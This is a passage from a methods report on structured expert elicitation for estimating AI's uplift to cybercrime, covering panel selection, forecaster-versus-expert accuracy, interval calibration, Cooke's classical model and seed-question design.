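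*Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014) reports four surveys on cybersecurity topics, with 271 respondents in total. Neither years of experience nor self-declared knowledge correlated significantly with calibration. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable than others tended to be more experienced, so self-ratings may mostly be another measure of experience. The only useful indicator was agreement with the other respondents, which had an average correlation of 0.41 with calibration. That accounts for about a sixth of the variation in calibration between people, so it is some help when the organisers have no seed questions. But it can't help when most of the panel makes the same mistake, because the person who is right then looks like the outlier.

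Burgman and colleagues suggest that experience helps in some fields and not in others because feedback differs. Weather forecasters improve with practice because they make predictions under their own names and see the results the next day. People learn much less from weak or delayed feedback. A security specialist may learn quickly whether a particular defence stopped a particular attack, but seldom learns what share of all such attacks succeeded. Public data on cyber risk are so limited that an 18-month forecasting platform, described in *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023), was set up partly to produce more. There is hardly any feedback yet on the effect of AI on crime.

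Expertise can help with one part of a question and not another. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* is a blog review of a study in which academics predicted experimental results. It reports that full professors did no better than doctoral students, and economists no better than psychologists. The academics were better than lay people at predicting the numerical result of each version of the experiment, but about equally good at ranking the versions.

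Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists forecast nuclear proliferation better than non-specialists did, but had no advantage in forecasting border changes. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022 the researchers could score all of these forecasts. On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057, where lower is better. On borders the scores were 0.097 and 0.092. The nuclear specialists' advantage came mainly from distinguishing countries that would become nuclear powers from those that wouldn't. Their calibration was almost the same as the non-specialists'.

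The groups were small, with only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues call their own measures of expertise inadequate. The difference may arise because a weapons programme has technical bottlenecks that specialists can follow for years, while wars and political crises change borders. If so, security specialists might have an advantage in judging whether a group could build a piece of malware, but a much smaller one in judging how many people would take up the crime.

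### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct comparison of specialists and forecasters on AI comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters to answer 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament was designed to test whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-run questions was correlated with particular views on the long-run risks.

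By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were nearly equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

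On AI the two groups were further apart. The table gives the probability that each group had put on the outcome that actually occurred.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
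| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts had given the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters had, and both groups had underestimated AI. These four results are only limited evidence that organisers should trust specialists on AI, because all of them followed from unexpectedly fast progress in language models. Anyone who was optimistic about that progress in 2022 did better on all four.

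The experts' better scores on AI may owe as much to general optimism about technology as to knowledge of AI. They expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did on both the AI and climate questions, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

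Individual participants of either kind failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The no-change rule would have been useless for the AI results in the table, because it predicts that AI stops improving. So a panel's overall record on a mixed set of questions may be a poor guide to how it will do on fast-moving subjects.

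The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to believe, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. This matters for AI catastrophes, about which the groups disagreed a lot. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.4% and domain experts at 3%. The post points out that even survival to 2100 wouldn't settle the matter, because the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.6% and the experts 97%, which favours the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. It adds that participants had little reason to work hard on the difference between such small numbers.

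More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed the existence of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Who gets on to the panel

Some studies set a formal entry rule. The 272 participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) needed either two years' experience in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI laboratory or a policy institute, or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Outsiders can check a rule like this, but a specialist in AI ethics could satisfy it and then rate the vulnerability of 14 industry sectors while probably knowing very little about most of them.

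An entry rule also doesn't control who accepts the invitation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organiser invites 40 qualified people, half of whom expect AI to make cybercrime much worse. If 30% of that half accept and 15% of the others do, the panel has six worried members and three unworried ones, though the invitees were evenly divided. Inviting 400 people would produce 60 and 30, so the bigger panel would look more authoritative but have the same bias. Organisers can at least ask those who decline for a single rough estimate, which takes a minute and shows whether they differ from those who accepted.

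People also drop out of panels. For the pilot, Murray and colleagues invited 20 people, and 11 accepted. Two of them could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered everything. The organisers then removed two people's answers, because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misread the question, which left five complete sets. Removing misread answers is reasonable, but anyone who decides afterwards which answers count could unintentionally remove inconvenient ones. Testing everyone's understanding before they give a number would be safer.

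The amount of work affects who can take part. Those who could accept payment got $200 for the pilot's two-hour workshop. The later ransomware study asked each expert for about 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons, and then a second round, which takes weeks or months. Murray and colleagues let the experts work in their own time, partly to avoid tiring them, and mention in their companion paper on method how hard it is to gather many specialists for a fixed period. Even so, one expert's figure for the effect of AI in the ransomware study was only a third of the organisers' baseline, and another expert gave the same figure for every task, however difficult. Fatigue is one plausible cause. A long, poorly paid exercise also favours people with flexible jobs or a strong prior interest in the subject.

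Experts' employers may also benefit from a particular answer. A company that sells security products benefits if people fear AI-assisted attacks, while an AI developer may prefer a low figure that justifies releasing its next system. The nine pilot participants who agreed to be named worked for Cisco, Pattern Labs, the French research institute Inria, a policy institute, the US cybersecurity agency and Britain's AI Security Institute. Murray and colleagues put people from the same organisation into different groups, and gave each group members from both the public and private sectors. This keeps colleagues from reinforcing each other's views, but none of the named participants worked for a developer of leading AI systems, which might have favoured lower estimates. One participant was also an author of the pilot, and three others later became authors of the nine-scenario study that used the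 same approach. Because the two studies have so many people in common, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent studies would be.

It's unclear how much such interests distort estimates. Tetlock and colleagues tested the suspicion that specialists exaggerate the dangers they study because their careers depend on people taking those dangers seriously. Nuclear specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but by less than non-specialists. Forecasts of border changes were too low on average among specialists and non-specialists alike. But the participants were promised anonymity and had no employer waiting for the result, so this was a fairly weak test.

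Forecasting tournaments give people a reason to be honest, because the Brier score rewards those who state what they really believe. Nobody can score an estimate of AI uplift this way, but organisers can publish each member's employer and funding, and recalculate the result without the members who have an obvious stake. Suppose three employees of security companies give 60%, 65% and 70%, and the other six members give 20%, 25%, 25%, 30%, 30% and 35%. The average is 40% with the three and 27.5% without them. The three may be biased or may know something the others don't, so organisers can read their written reasons most carefully.

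### How many people

There is no agreed size for a panel. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025), which used the Delphi method on a software question, notes that 15 to 20 members is common. Its panel included 30 of the 50 people invited. According to earlier work cited by Murray and colleagues, Delphi studies rarely have fewer than ten participants, and researchers have no settled definition of a small sample.

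If panel members' errors are independent, averaging *n* answers divides the typical error by the square root of *n*. Five people reduce it to about 45% of one person's error, 20 people to 22%, and 100 people to 10%, so going from one expert to five helps more than going from five to 100. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the whole panel shares. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, using the median forecast instead of an individual's improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters.

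A larger panel is also more likely to include someone with rare knowledge. If one invited person in ten understands both AI and cyberattacks, a panel of nine has a 61% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of 30 has a 96% chance. Looking for such a person directly takes less effort than recruiting 21 more members. According to the guidance that Murray and colleagues followed, discussion groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion, so a panel of 20 would need at least four groups.

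### What a mixed panel can repair

Specialists and forecasters can correct some of each other's mistakes. A forecaster may notice that someone's yearly and monthly probabilities are inconsistent, and a security specialist can explain why an attack the forecaster imagines would fail. In the ransomware study, superforecasters led the discussion and cybersecurity experts gave the estimates. This arrangement brings skill with probabilities into the discussion, but that skill may not carry over into the estimates the experts make afterwards.

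A mixed panel can't correct an error that both groups make in the same direction. On the mathematics Olympiad question, the superforecasters gave 2.3% and the experts 8.6%, so no weighted average of the two could have exceeded 8.6%. An organiser who expects AI to surprise everyone again has to allow for that in the wording of the question, for example by asking for an estimate that assumes AI already has the capability.

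New evidence may reduce disagreement more than a better mix of panellists would. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents forecast the result of a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, which tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work in molecular biology. After they learned the trial's results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range. Because they learned both, it is hard to say which narrowed the range. But participants in the 2022 tournament also argued with one another, without any such trial to refer to, and still ended up far apart on AI.

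Sometimes organisers can divide a question so that nobody needs to know both fields. AI specialists could estimate how much time a system saves on a specific programming task, and security specialists could then estimate what a gang would do with that time. But it is hard to choose which quantity the first group should estimate for the second. If gangs fail mostly because defenders notice them, time saved on programming is the wrong thing to measure, and both groups may lack the knowledge to realise this.

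### Recording expertise for each question

Labelling someone an "expert" for the whole exercise hides differences between topics. In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters to rate their expertise on nuclear weapons and on borders separately, using a five-point scale, and to choose one of the top two points only if they had published on the topic. Eleven of the 34 qualified for the top two points on nuclear weapons and nine on borders. Without separate ratings, the researchers couldn't have found that expertise helped with one topic and not the other.

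For a panel on AI and cybercrime, it is better to ask candidates about recent, specific experience than about their general knowledge, since people who rate their own knowledge highly don't seem to be better calibrated.

| What the answer depends on | What to ask each member | Likely error if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| How the attack works | Have you investigated or defended against this type of attack in the past three years? | Leaving out the ways in which it fails |
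| What the AI system can do | Have you used a current system for this type of technical work in the past six months? | Judging by an older system, or by what people find hard |
| What criminals choose to do | Have you studied or dealt with groups like this one? | Assuming that everyone who can attack will |
| How to state a probability | Have you made forecasts that somebody scored? | Rounding small chances to zero, or giving inconsistent figures |

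The six-month limit is short because AI's abilities in this area are changing faster than anyone can evaluate them, as the National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* points out. Experience from a year ago may be with a much weaker system.

A record of each member's experience can help the organisers explain a strange answer. Suppose four of nine members have recently used a current AI system, and they estimate twice as much uplift as the other five on questions that depend on test scores, but the two groups agree on questions about ransom payments. The gap probably comes from knowledge of AI, and the organisers could show all nine members what a current system does and ask again. If the groups differed just as much on ransom payments, the cause would more likely be a general difference in outlook, and a demonstration wouldn't help much.

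*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reporting the recruitment rule, the size of the panel and how many people left between rounds. It also says that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". When a question spans two fields, readers also need to know how many panellists had any experience of the part they were estimating. If only two of nine did, the published range is based mainly on the guesses of the other seven, and the organisers should say so next to the range.

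## Asking for ranges and testing whether they are too narrow

A panellist who answers "40%" might be surprised if the true value were 35%, or might find even 10% plausible. The organisers can't tell which from a single number, so they also ask for an uncertainty range. Most people make their ranges too narrow, and the organisers can find out by how much only by testing the panel on questions whose answers they can check.

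### Two formats

In one common format, the organisers fix the probabilities and the expert supplies the values. The expert gives a 5th percentile, which the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a 50th percentile (the median) and a 95th. The 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90% range. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reproduces a question of this kind from a study of melting ice sheets. The question is how many millimetres run-off from Greenland will have added to sea level if the world warms by 5 °C by 2100, with blanks for the 5%, 50% and 95% values. Some organisers also ask for the 25th and 75th percentiles, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018).

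The IDEA protocol uses a four-step question. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then says how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest. Because the expert chooses the confidence level, they do not have to work out a 5th percentile.

The organisers then have to convert everyone's range to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is that 20% of attacks succeed, and they are 70% confident that the true figure is between 10% and 40%. The simplest conversion to a 90% range multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, or about 1.3, which gives about 7% to 46%. If the expert's belief tails off like a bell curve on each side, the multiplier should be about 1.6, which gives about 4% to 52%. The simple conversion can therefore make a range too narrow even if the expert's own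 answer was sound. Asking for fixed percentiles avoids this step, although with either format the organisers usually fit a curve to the answers before combining them.

### How overconfident people are

Haran's dissertation reports that people's 90% ranges typically contain the correct answer about half the time. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested whether the format of the question makes a difference. In two studies, epidemiologists and public health experts (21 and 24 people) predicted rates of infectious disease, and in a third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. The studies compared the four-step question with a three-point version, in which the organisers set the confidence level and the expert gives only the two limits and a best guess.

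Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident by about 12 percentage points. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on earlier research, but the earlier studies used different people and questions. Their own comparison of the two question formats is better evidence, and it favoured the four-step question by 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18. The four-step question probably helps, but the benefit could be close to zero, and none of the participants worked in security.

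Haran's remedy is to divide all the possible values into intervals and ask for the probability of each. This reduces overconfidence and sometimes removes it. Halstead and Righetti used a similar format, with bands of worm damage, and tiny probabilities of enormous losses inflated the expected damage.

In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more demanding training modestly reduced their overconfidence. Any panel could spare that much time, but football results arrive weekly and nobody gets such feedback on AI-assisted crime. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* (Park and Budescu, 2015) reanalysed data from two earlier studies and found that combining several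 people's ranges also reduces overconfidence.

Murray and colleagues report that the experts in the ransomware study varied greatly in how confident they were. The ranges alone can't show who was right to be confident, and the six-step method does not test the experts on questions with known answers.

### Cooke's classical model

Cooke, Mendel and Thijs proposed such a test in 1988, and it became the core of the classical model. The experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the target questions and for a set of seed questions. The organisers score each expert on the seed questions and use that score to weight the expert's answers to the target questions.

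An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals. If the expert is calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the two middle ones and 5% in the highest. The organisers count where the true values actually fell and measure the mismatch with the statistic

T = 2N Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where N is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true values in an interval, *p* is the expected share, and the sum runs over the four intervals. An empty interval contributes zero. T is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge.

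The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. The organisers get it by comparing T with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (the four shares must add up to one, so only three can vary freely). The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose there are 10 seed questions, and 2, 3, 3 and 2 true values fall in the four intervals. The shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so T is 20 × (0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln 0.667), or about 6.2. The score is about 0.10, which means a calibrated expert would do at least this badly about one time in ten. The expert's 90% ranges missed four of the ten true values, when they should have missed about one, but by this test that is only weak evidence against the expert.

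Colson and Cooke also give a simpler, stricter test, based on the chance that a calibrated expert would miss at least a given number of times in ten. That chance is 0.07 for three misses, 0.01 for four and 0.002 for five. The four-interval test is less strict here because it checks for several faults at once: too many misses, misses mostly on one side, and medians set too high or too low. The expert in the example has only the first. A mismatch of 6.2 is quite likely to arise by chance somewhere among the three, but unlikely to arise by chance in the number of misses alone. The simple count is therefore also useful to organisers who worry mainly about narrow ranges.

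Suppose there are 20 seed questions and the true values fall in the same proportions (4, 6, 6 and 4). T doubles to about 12.4, and the score drops to about 0.006. The expert's ranges are no worse than before, but there is twice as much evidence that they are too narrow. A calibration score therefore depends on both how badly calibrated an expert is and how many questions they answered, so comparing scores from panels with different numbers of seed questions is misleading.

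Ten questions are still enough to detect most of the overconfidence that Haran describes. If someone's 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time, and the misses are equally likely on either side, the score will be below 0.05 about three times out of four.

### From scores to weights

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the classical model also has an information score. For each question, the organisers set a background range that covers every expert's answers and the true value, plus 10% on either side. They calculate Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the share of the background range that an interval takes up, and average the result over the questions. The score is high if the expert puts most of the probability in a small part of the background range.

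An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. The table applies this to the three invented experts from the start of this report, who each gave 90% ranges for 20 quantities. For simplicity, it assumes that each expert gives the same range for every question, that the three experts' medians are 20%, 22% and 40%, and that the background range runs from 0% to 100%.

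| Expert | Typical range | True values in the four intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% to 40% | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 97% |
| B | 20% to 25% | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.42 | under 0.1% |
| C | 1% to 95% | 0, 10, 9, 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 3% |

B's ranges are almost three times as informative as A's, but B's calibration score is about 7,000 times lower. In real studies, according to Colson and Cooke, experts' information scores also typically differ by a factor of about three, while their calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

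The standard version also has a cut-off, and experts whose calibration score is below it get no weight. The organisers score the combined panel on the seed questions as if it were one more expert, and choose the cut-off that gives it the best score. The cut-off also has a theoretical purpose, which is to ensure that experts maximise their expected long-run score by stating what they really believe. In practice it often leaves very few people. In 15 of 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, the version with a constant weight for each expert gave all the weight to one person.

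Their main example is a study of what invasive species cost the Great Lakes region. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water use in 2006, before the official figures came out. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. An equal average of all nine scored 0.044, and the weighted combination, which used only two experts, scored 0.928. The two combinations had similar medians, but the equal average's 90% ranges were 34% wider on average.

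### How experts have scored

The 33 studies date from 2006 to early 2015 and used between 7 and 17 seed questions each. Colson and Cooke scored 320 experts, of whom 87 had a calibration score above 0.05. If everyone had been calibrated, only about one expert in twenty would have scored below 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001. About a fifth of the studies had no expert above 0.05, but roughly two-thirds had at least two.

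*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found much the same in 45 published studies, which probably overlap with those 33. Of 453 experts, 75.1% had calibration scores below 0.05.

Two panels in Calleo's collection are closer to cybercrime than those on fisheries or disease, because they dealt with what violent people do. The panel on political violence had 21 seed questions, such as how many terrorist attacks occurred in each of eight world regions in 2016. All 15 experts who answered every question scored below 0.001, as did six of the eight experts on the other panel, which covered terrorism and conflict. There is no obvious reason to expect cybersecurity specialists to do much better without training.

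### Do performance weights work on new questions?

Weighting experts by their scores is worthwhile only if it improves answers to questions that were not used in the scoring. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that on the seed questions, which are used for scoring, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that such comparisons use the same questions, and the same product of scores, both to set the weights and to judge the method, which favors performance weights.

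Robert Clemen raised the problem of new questions in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and checked the combined answer to the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng did the same with more studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weights in their first analysis of 28 studies, but not in their second analysis of 40.

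Cooke replied that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so an average of their answers gives heads 50%. If you remove one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the weighted answer becomes 68% heads and 32% tails. You then test that answer on the tail you removed. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the method does badly on every toss. This is a real flaw in the test, but the example uses a simpler weighting rule than the classical model does, and only two experts with extreme views, so it doesn't show how much the bias affected Clemen's results.

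Colson and Cooke removed larger groups of questions instead. Ten seed questions, for example, can be split in 45 ways into eight that set the weights and two held back for the test. They tried every such split in each of the 33 studies, and performance weights did better on average in 26. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be about one in a thousand. But the advantage was much smaller on new questions. The ratio of the two methods' combined scores was typically 3.4 on the original questions and 1.4 on the questions held back.

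The gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, performance weights were about twice as informative as equal weights, but their calibration score was about a quarter lower. Colson and Cooke consider this drop small, since individual experts' scores differ by factors of thousands. The drop is more worrying for estimates of AI risk, because a developer who relies on a range that is too narrow may ignore the losses that matter most.

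Calleo's simulations suggest that the cut-off may be a large part of the problem. With eight simulated experts and 20 seed questions, weights without a cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Weights with the cut-off did little or no better than equal weights, because nearly all the weight went to one or two experts. Calleo measured error with a standard score for percentiles rather than the classical model's own score, so this result avoids one of the critics' objections. But the simulated experts were exactly as biased on the new questions as on the seed questions, and the dispute is about whether real experts are that consistent.

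Performance weights seem to outperform equal weights on average when the seed questions are good, but not by enough to rely on them when the seed questions are doubtful. In their cross-validation paper, Colson and Cooke found that the best expert's calibration score was the strongest predictor of how much the weights would help, so weighting gains little if nobody on the panel is calibrated.

### Seed questions with a common cause

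The formula for the calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent. Suppose an organiser asks for next year's number of ransomware victims in each of ten countries, and the police then shut down the largest gang, so all ten numbers fall. An expert with reasonable ranges might miss on most of them because of this one surprise, and the score would count it as many separate mistakes.

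Calleo simulated calibrated experts to see how often this happens. About 25% of them scored below 0.05 on 20 strongly related questions, and 68% did on 100, although only 5% should have. Adding related questions made the problem worse because each one counted as new evidence but added little information. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a very large set is equivalent to at most about 15 independent questions.

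The correction divides T by a "design effect", the number of related questions that carry as much information as one independent question. In the 20-question example, a design effect of 2 brings T back down from 12.4 to 6.2 and raises the score from 0.006 to 0.10.

On the political violence panel, Calleo estimated that the 21 questions were equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and correcting for this raised the scores. The best expert's score rose from below 0.001 to 0.047, with a range of 0.011 to 0.100 depending on how Calleo modelled the relationship between the questions. The panel as a whole still looked badly calibrated under every version of the correction.

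No correction can fully separate a surprise that affected every answer from a bias that every expert shares, because both make the true values fall in the same intervals. Data from several earlier years would help, since a surprise should vary from year to year, but there are hardly any earlier years of data on AI-assisted crime.

### The ice-sheet study

Organisers can soon check the answers to seed questions, but the target question may concern conditions that nobody has seen. The closest precedent for this difficulty is *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), which estimates how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to sea level. Computer models predict this poorly because scientists don't understand some of the processes and have only about 25 years of satellite observations.

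Twenty-two experts met in two workshops in 2018, one in the United States and one in Britain, and answered identical questions. Each expert gave 72 sets of percentiles, covering snow accumulation, run-off and the discharge of ice into the sea for three ice sheets, four dates from 2050 to 2300 and two levels of warming. The organisers specified the warming so that disagreement about the climate wouldn't affect the answers about ice, much as the ransomware panel's organisers specified what the AI system could do. They scored the experts on seed questions from their own field and weighted them with the classical model.

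| Warming | Year | Median sea-level rise from ice sheets | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 2100 | 26 cm | 3 to 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 2100 | 51 cm | 7 to 178 cm |
| 5 °C | 2300 | 225 cm | 14 to 988 cm |

These ranges are very wide, and they had grown since an earlier panel on the same subject, although the science had advanced in the meantime. Researchers had learned of new processes that might speed up the loss of ice, such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs, and didn't know how strong they were. More research can therefore widen an honest range. The upper end of the panel's 17–83% range for 2100 was also almost three times that of the main international climate assessment of 2013, after adjustment for the different warming. (Lorenz and Fritz later repeated the exercise with language models.)

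The seed questions made these ranges more credible, because they showed which experts knew how uncertain they were about ice. But questions that somebody can answer now can't test judgements about instabilities that might begin only after 5 °C of warming. Another reason for caution is that, in the cross-validation study, equal weights did slightly better than performance weights on an ice-sheet panel of ten experts, which seems to be the earlier panel.

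Cybercrime is harder to predict than ice in one way, because criminals and defenders react to each other. Colson and Cooke, citing earlier work, warn that expertise in prediction may not exist at all when an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. Cybercrime is easier in another way, because panels usually estimate the coming year rather than the year 2300, so some of their assumptions can soon be checked.

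The Great Lakes study had a problem even closer to the one in estimating AI uplift. Its target questions were about what fishing and tourism would have been worth in 2006 if ships had never brought in foreign species. Its seed questions were about the real 2006, so they could test whether the experts understood the lakes as they were, but not whether they could judge what the lakes would have been like without those species. An estimate of AI uplift likewise compares the real world with one that nobody will observe.

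### Candidate seed questions for cybercrime and AI

General-knowledge questions are unsuitable for testing experts' ranges. Colson and Cooke say that experts answer them no better than other people, and that the results don't predict performance in the expert's field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment by Cooke and Goossens in which teachers at a technical institute did significantly better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and informativeness. Colson and Cooke recommend drawing test questions from forthcoming reports, unpublished data and unusual subgroups of existing data. The method isn't new to computer security. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) lists a 2012 paper on information-security risks among the selected publications.

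Five kinds of question seem worth considering for a panel on AI and cybercrime.

| Candidate question | What it tests | When the organisers know the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's reported losses from ransomware | Knowledge of the baseline | After a year or more | Reporting habits change as well as crime |
| The share of break-ins in an insurer's unpublished records where backups made payment unnecessary | Knowledge of how attacks fail | At once | One insurer's customers may be unusual |
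| The score of a new AI system on a hacking benchmark | Knowledge of AI | Within days or weeks | It says nothing about criminals |
| The share of attempts in which an AI system breaks into a simulated company network | Judgement of how AI skills carry over to attacks | After the organisers run the test | Real defenders react |
| The difference in success between novices with and without AI in a controlled trial | Judgement of uplift itself | When the trial ends | Trials are rare, and volunteers are not criminals |

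Reported losses are better suited to checking a panel afterwards than to weighting it beforehand, even though they are closest to what the panel has to estimate. The figures arrive too late for a decision about releasing a model now. Victims often don't report their losses, so an expert who is right about the amount of crime may be wrong about the statistics. Losses in different countries or industries in the same year also probably share causes, so a dozen questions about them might be worth only a few independent ones.

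Using the insurer's records avoids the delay and tests something AI specialists often get wrong. The organisers need to make sure nobody on the panel has seen the data, which may be difficult in a small field.

Benchmark scores are the easiest to collect. Lorenz and Fritz used them to test panels of language models. They hid one AI system's score, showed the panel the other systems' scores and asked for an estimate. The panels' average estimates were usually within about five percentage points of the true score, but their plausible ranges contained it in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz hadn't asked for ranges at any particular confidence level, so this isn't a strict test of calibration. It does show that accurate best guesses can come with ranges that are much too narrow. Organisers could give human panels the same task in an afternoon.

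An expert could predict benchmark scores accurately and know nothing about how a gang chooses its victims, yet the classical model would give that expert a high weight on both subjects. Its item-specific weights don't solve this, because they vary with how narrow the expert's ranges are on each question but use the same calibration score for every topic. The organisers could weight the same person differently on AI and on crime by using a separate set of seed questions for each. Each set would need at least ten questions, and preferably more.

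Controlled trials and attacks on simulated networks are the only candidate sources of seed questions that test how well an expert infers what people achieve with an AI system from what the system can do. But an uplift trial takes months and produces only a few numbers, which are correlated because they come from the same volunteers and the same AI system. Several small trials with different tasks would provide better seed questions than one large trial.

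A reasonable set might have 20 seed questions, with no more than five from any one source. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that adding seed questions measures experts better but takes up more of their time. For the ransomware experts, 20 more questions would have added about 40% to the work.

Even a good set of seed questions would be better at exposing overconfidence than at ruling it out. An expert whose ranges are far too narrow for next month's benchmark scores is unlikely to be more careful about how criminals will behave with an AI system that doesn't exist yet, but one who does well on the benchmark scores may still fail on that harder question. So for now it seems wiser to use seed questions to find overconfident panellists, show them their results and let them reconsider their ranges than to use the scores to decide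 whose opinion counts.

Organisers can also check for narrow ranges on the target questions themselves, without knowing the answers. Suppose nine experts each give a 90% range for the same quantity, and no single value lies inside more than five of the ranges. Then at most five of the nine ranges can contain the true value. If this happens on most of 50 questions, the experts' ranges are too narrow on average, since about eight in nine should contain the true value. Murray and colleagues could run this check on the answers they already have. Ranges that fail to overlap may also mean that the experts understood the question differently, so organisers should read the written reasons before blaming overconfidence. They can conclude very little from ranges that do overlap.

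## Discussion between rounds and the danger of groupthink

After the experts give their first ranges, the organisers show them each other's answers, let them discuss the differences and ask for new ranges. An expert who misread the question can then correct the mistake, but an expert who was right may give way because everyone else disagreed. Answers usually end up closer together in both cases, so agreement at the end is weak evidence that the panel is right.

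Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, describe groupthink as a group's tendency to care more about staying united than about being accurate, which can make its decisions badly overconfident. Even without a wish for unity, the most dogmatic member may sway the others without knowing the most, and people tend to discuss what they all know already and keep quiet about what only they know. Organisers choose a mixed panel on AI and cybercrime to bring different knowledge together, and much of that effort would be wasted if members didn't share what only they know.

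### What happens in the rounds

*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes a classic Delphi. In the first round, each expert writes down alone which issues matter, and a facilitator merges the replies into one questionnaire. The experts answer it with estimates in the second round. The facilitator then sends back the median and the quartiles (the limits of the middle half of the answers), and in the third round everyone may revise. Experts who stay outside the middle half may have to explain why, anonymously. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing, and the group's estimate is the mean or median of the final answers.

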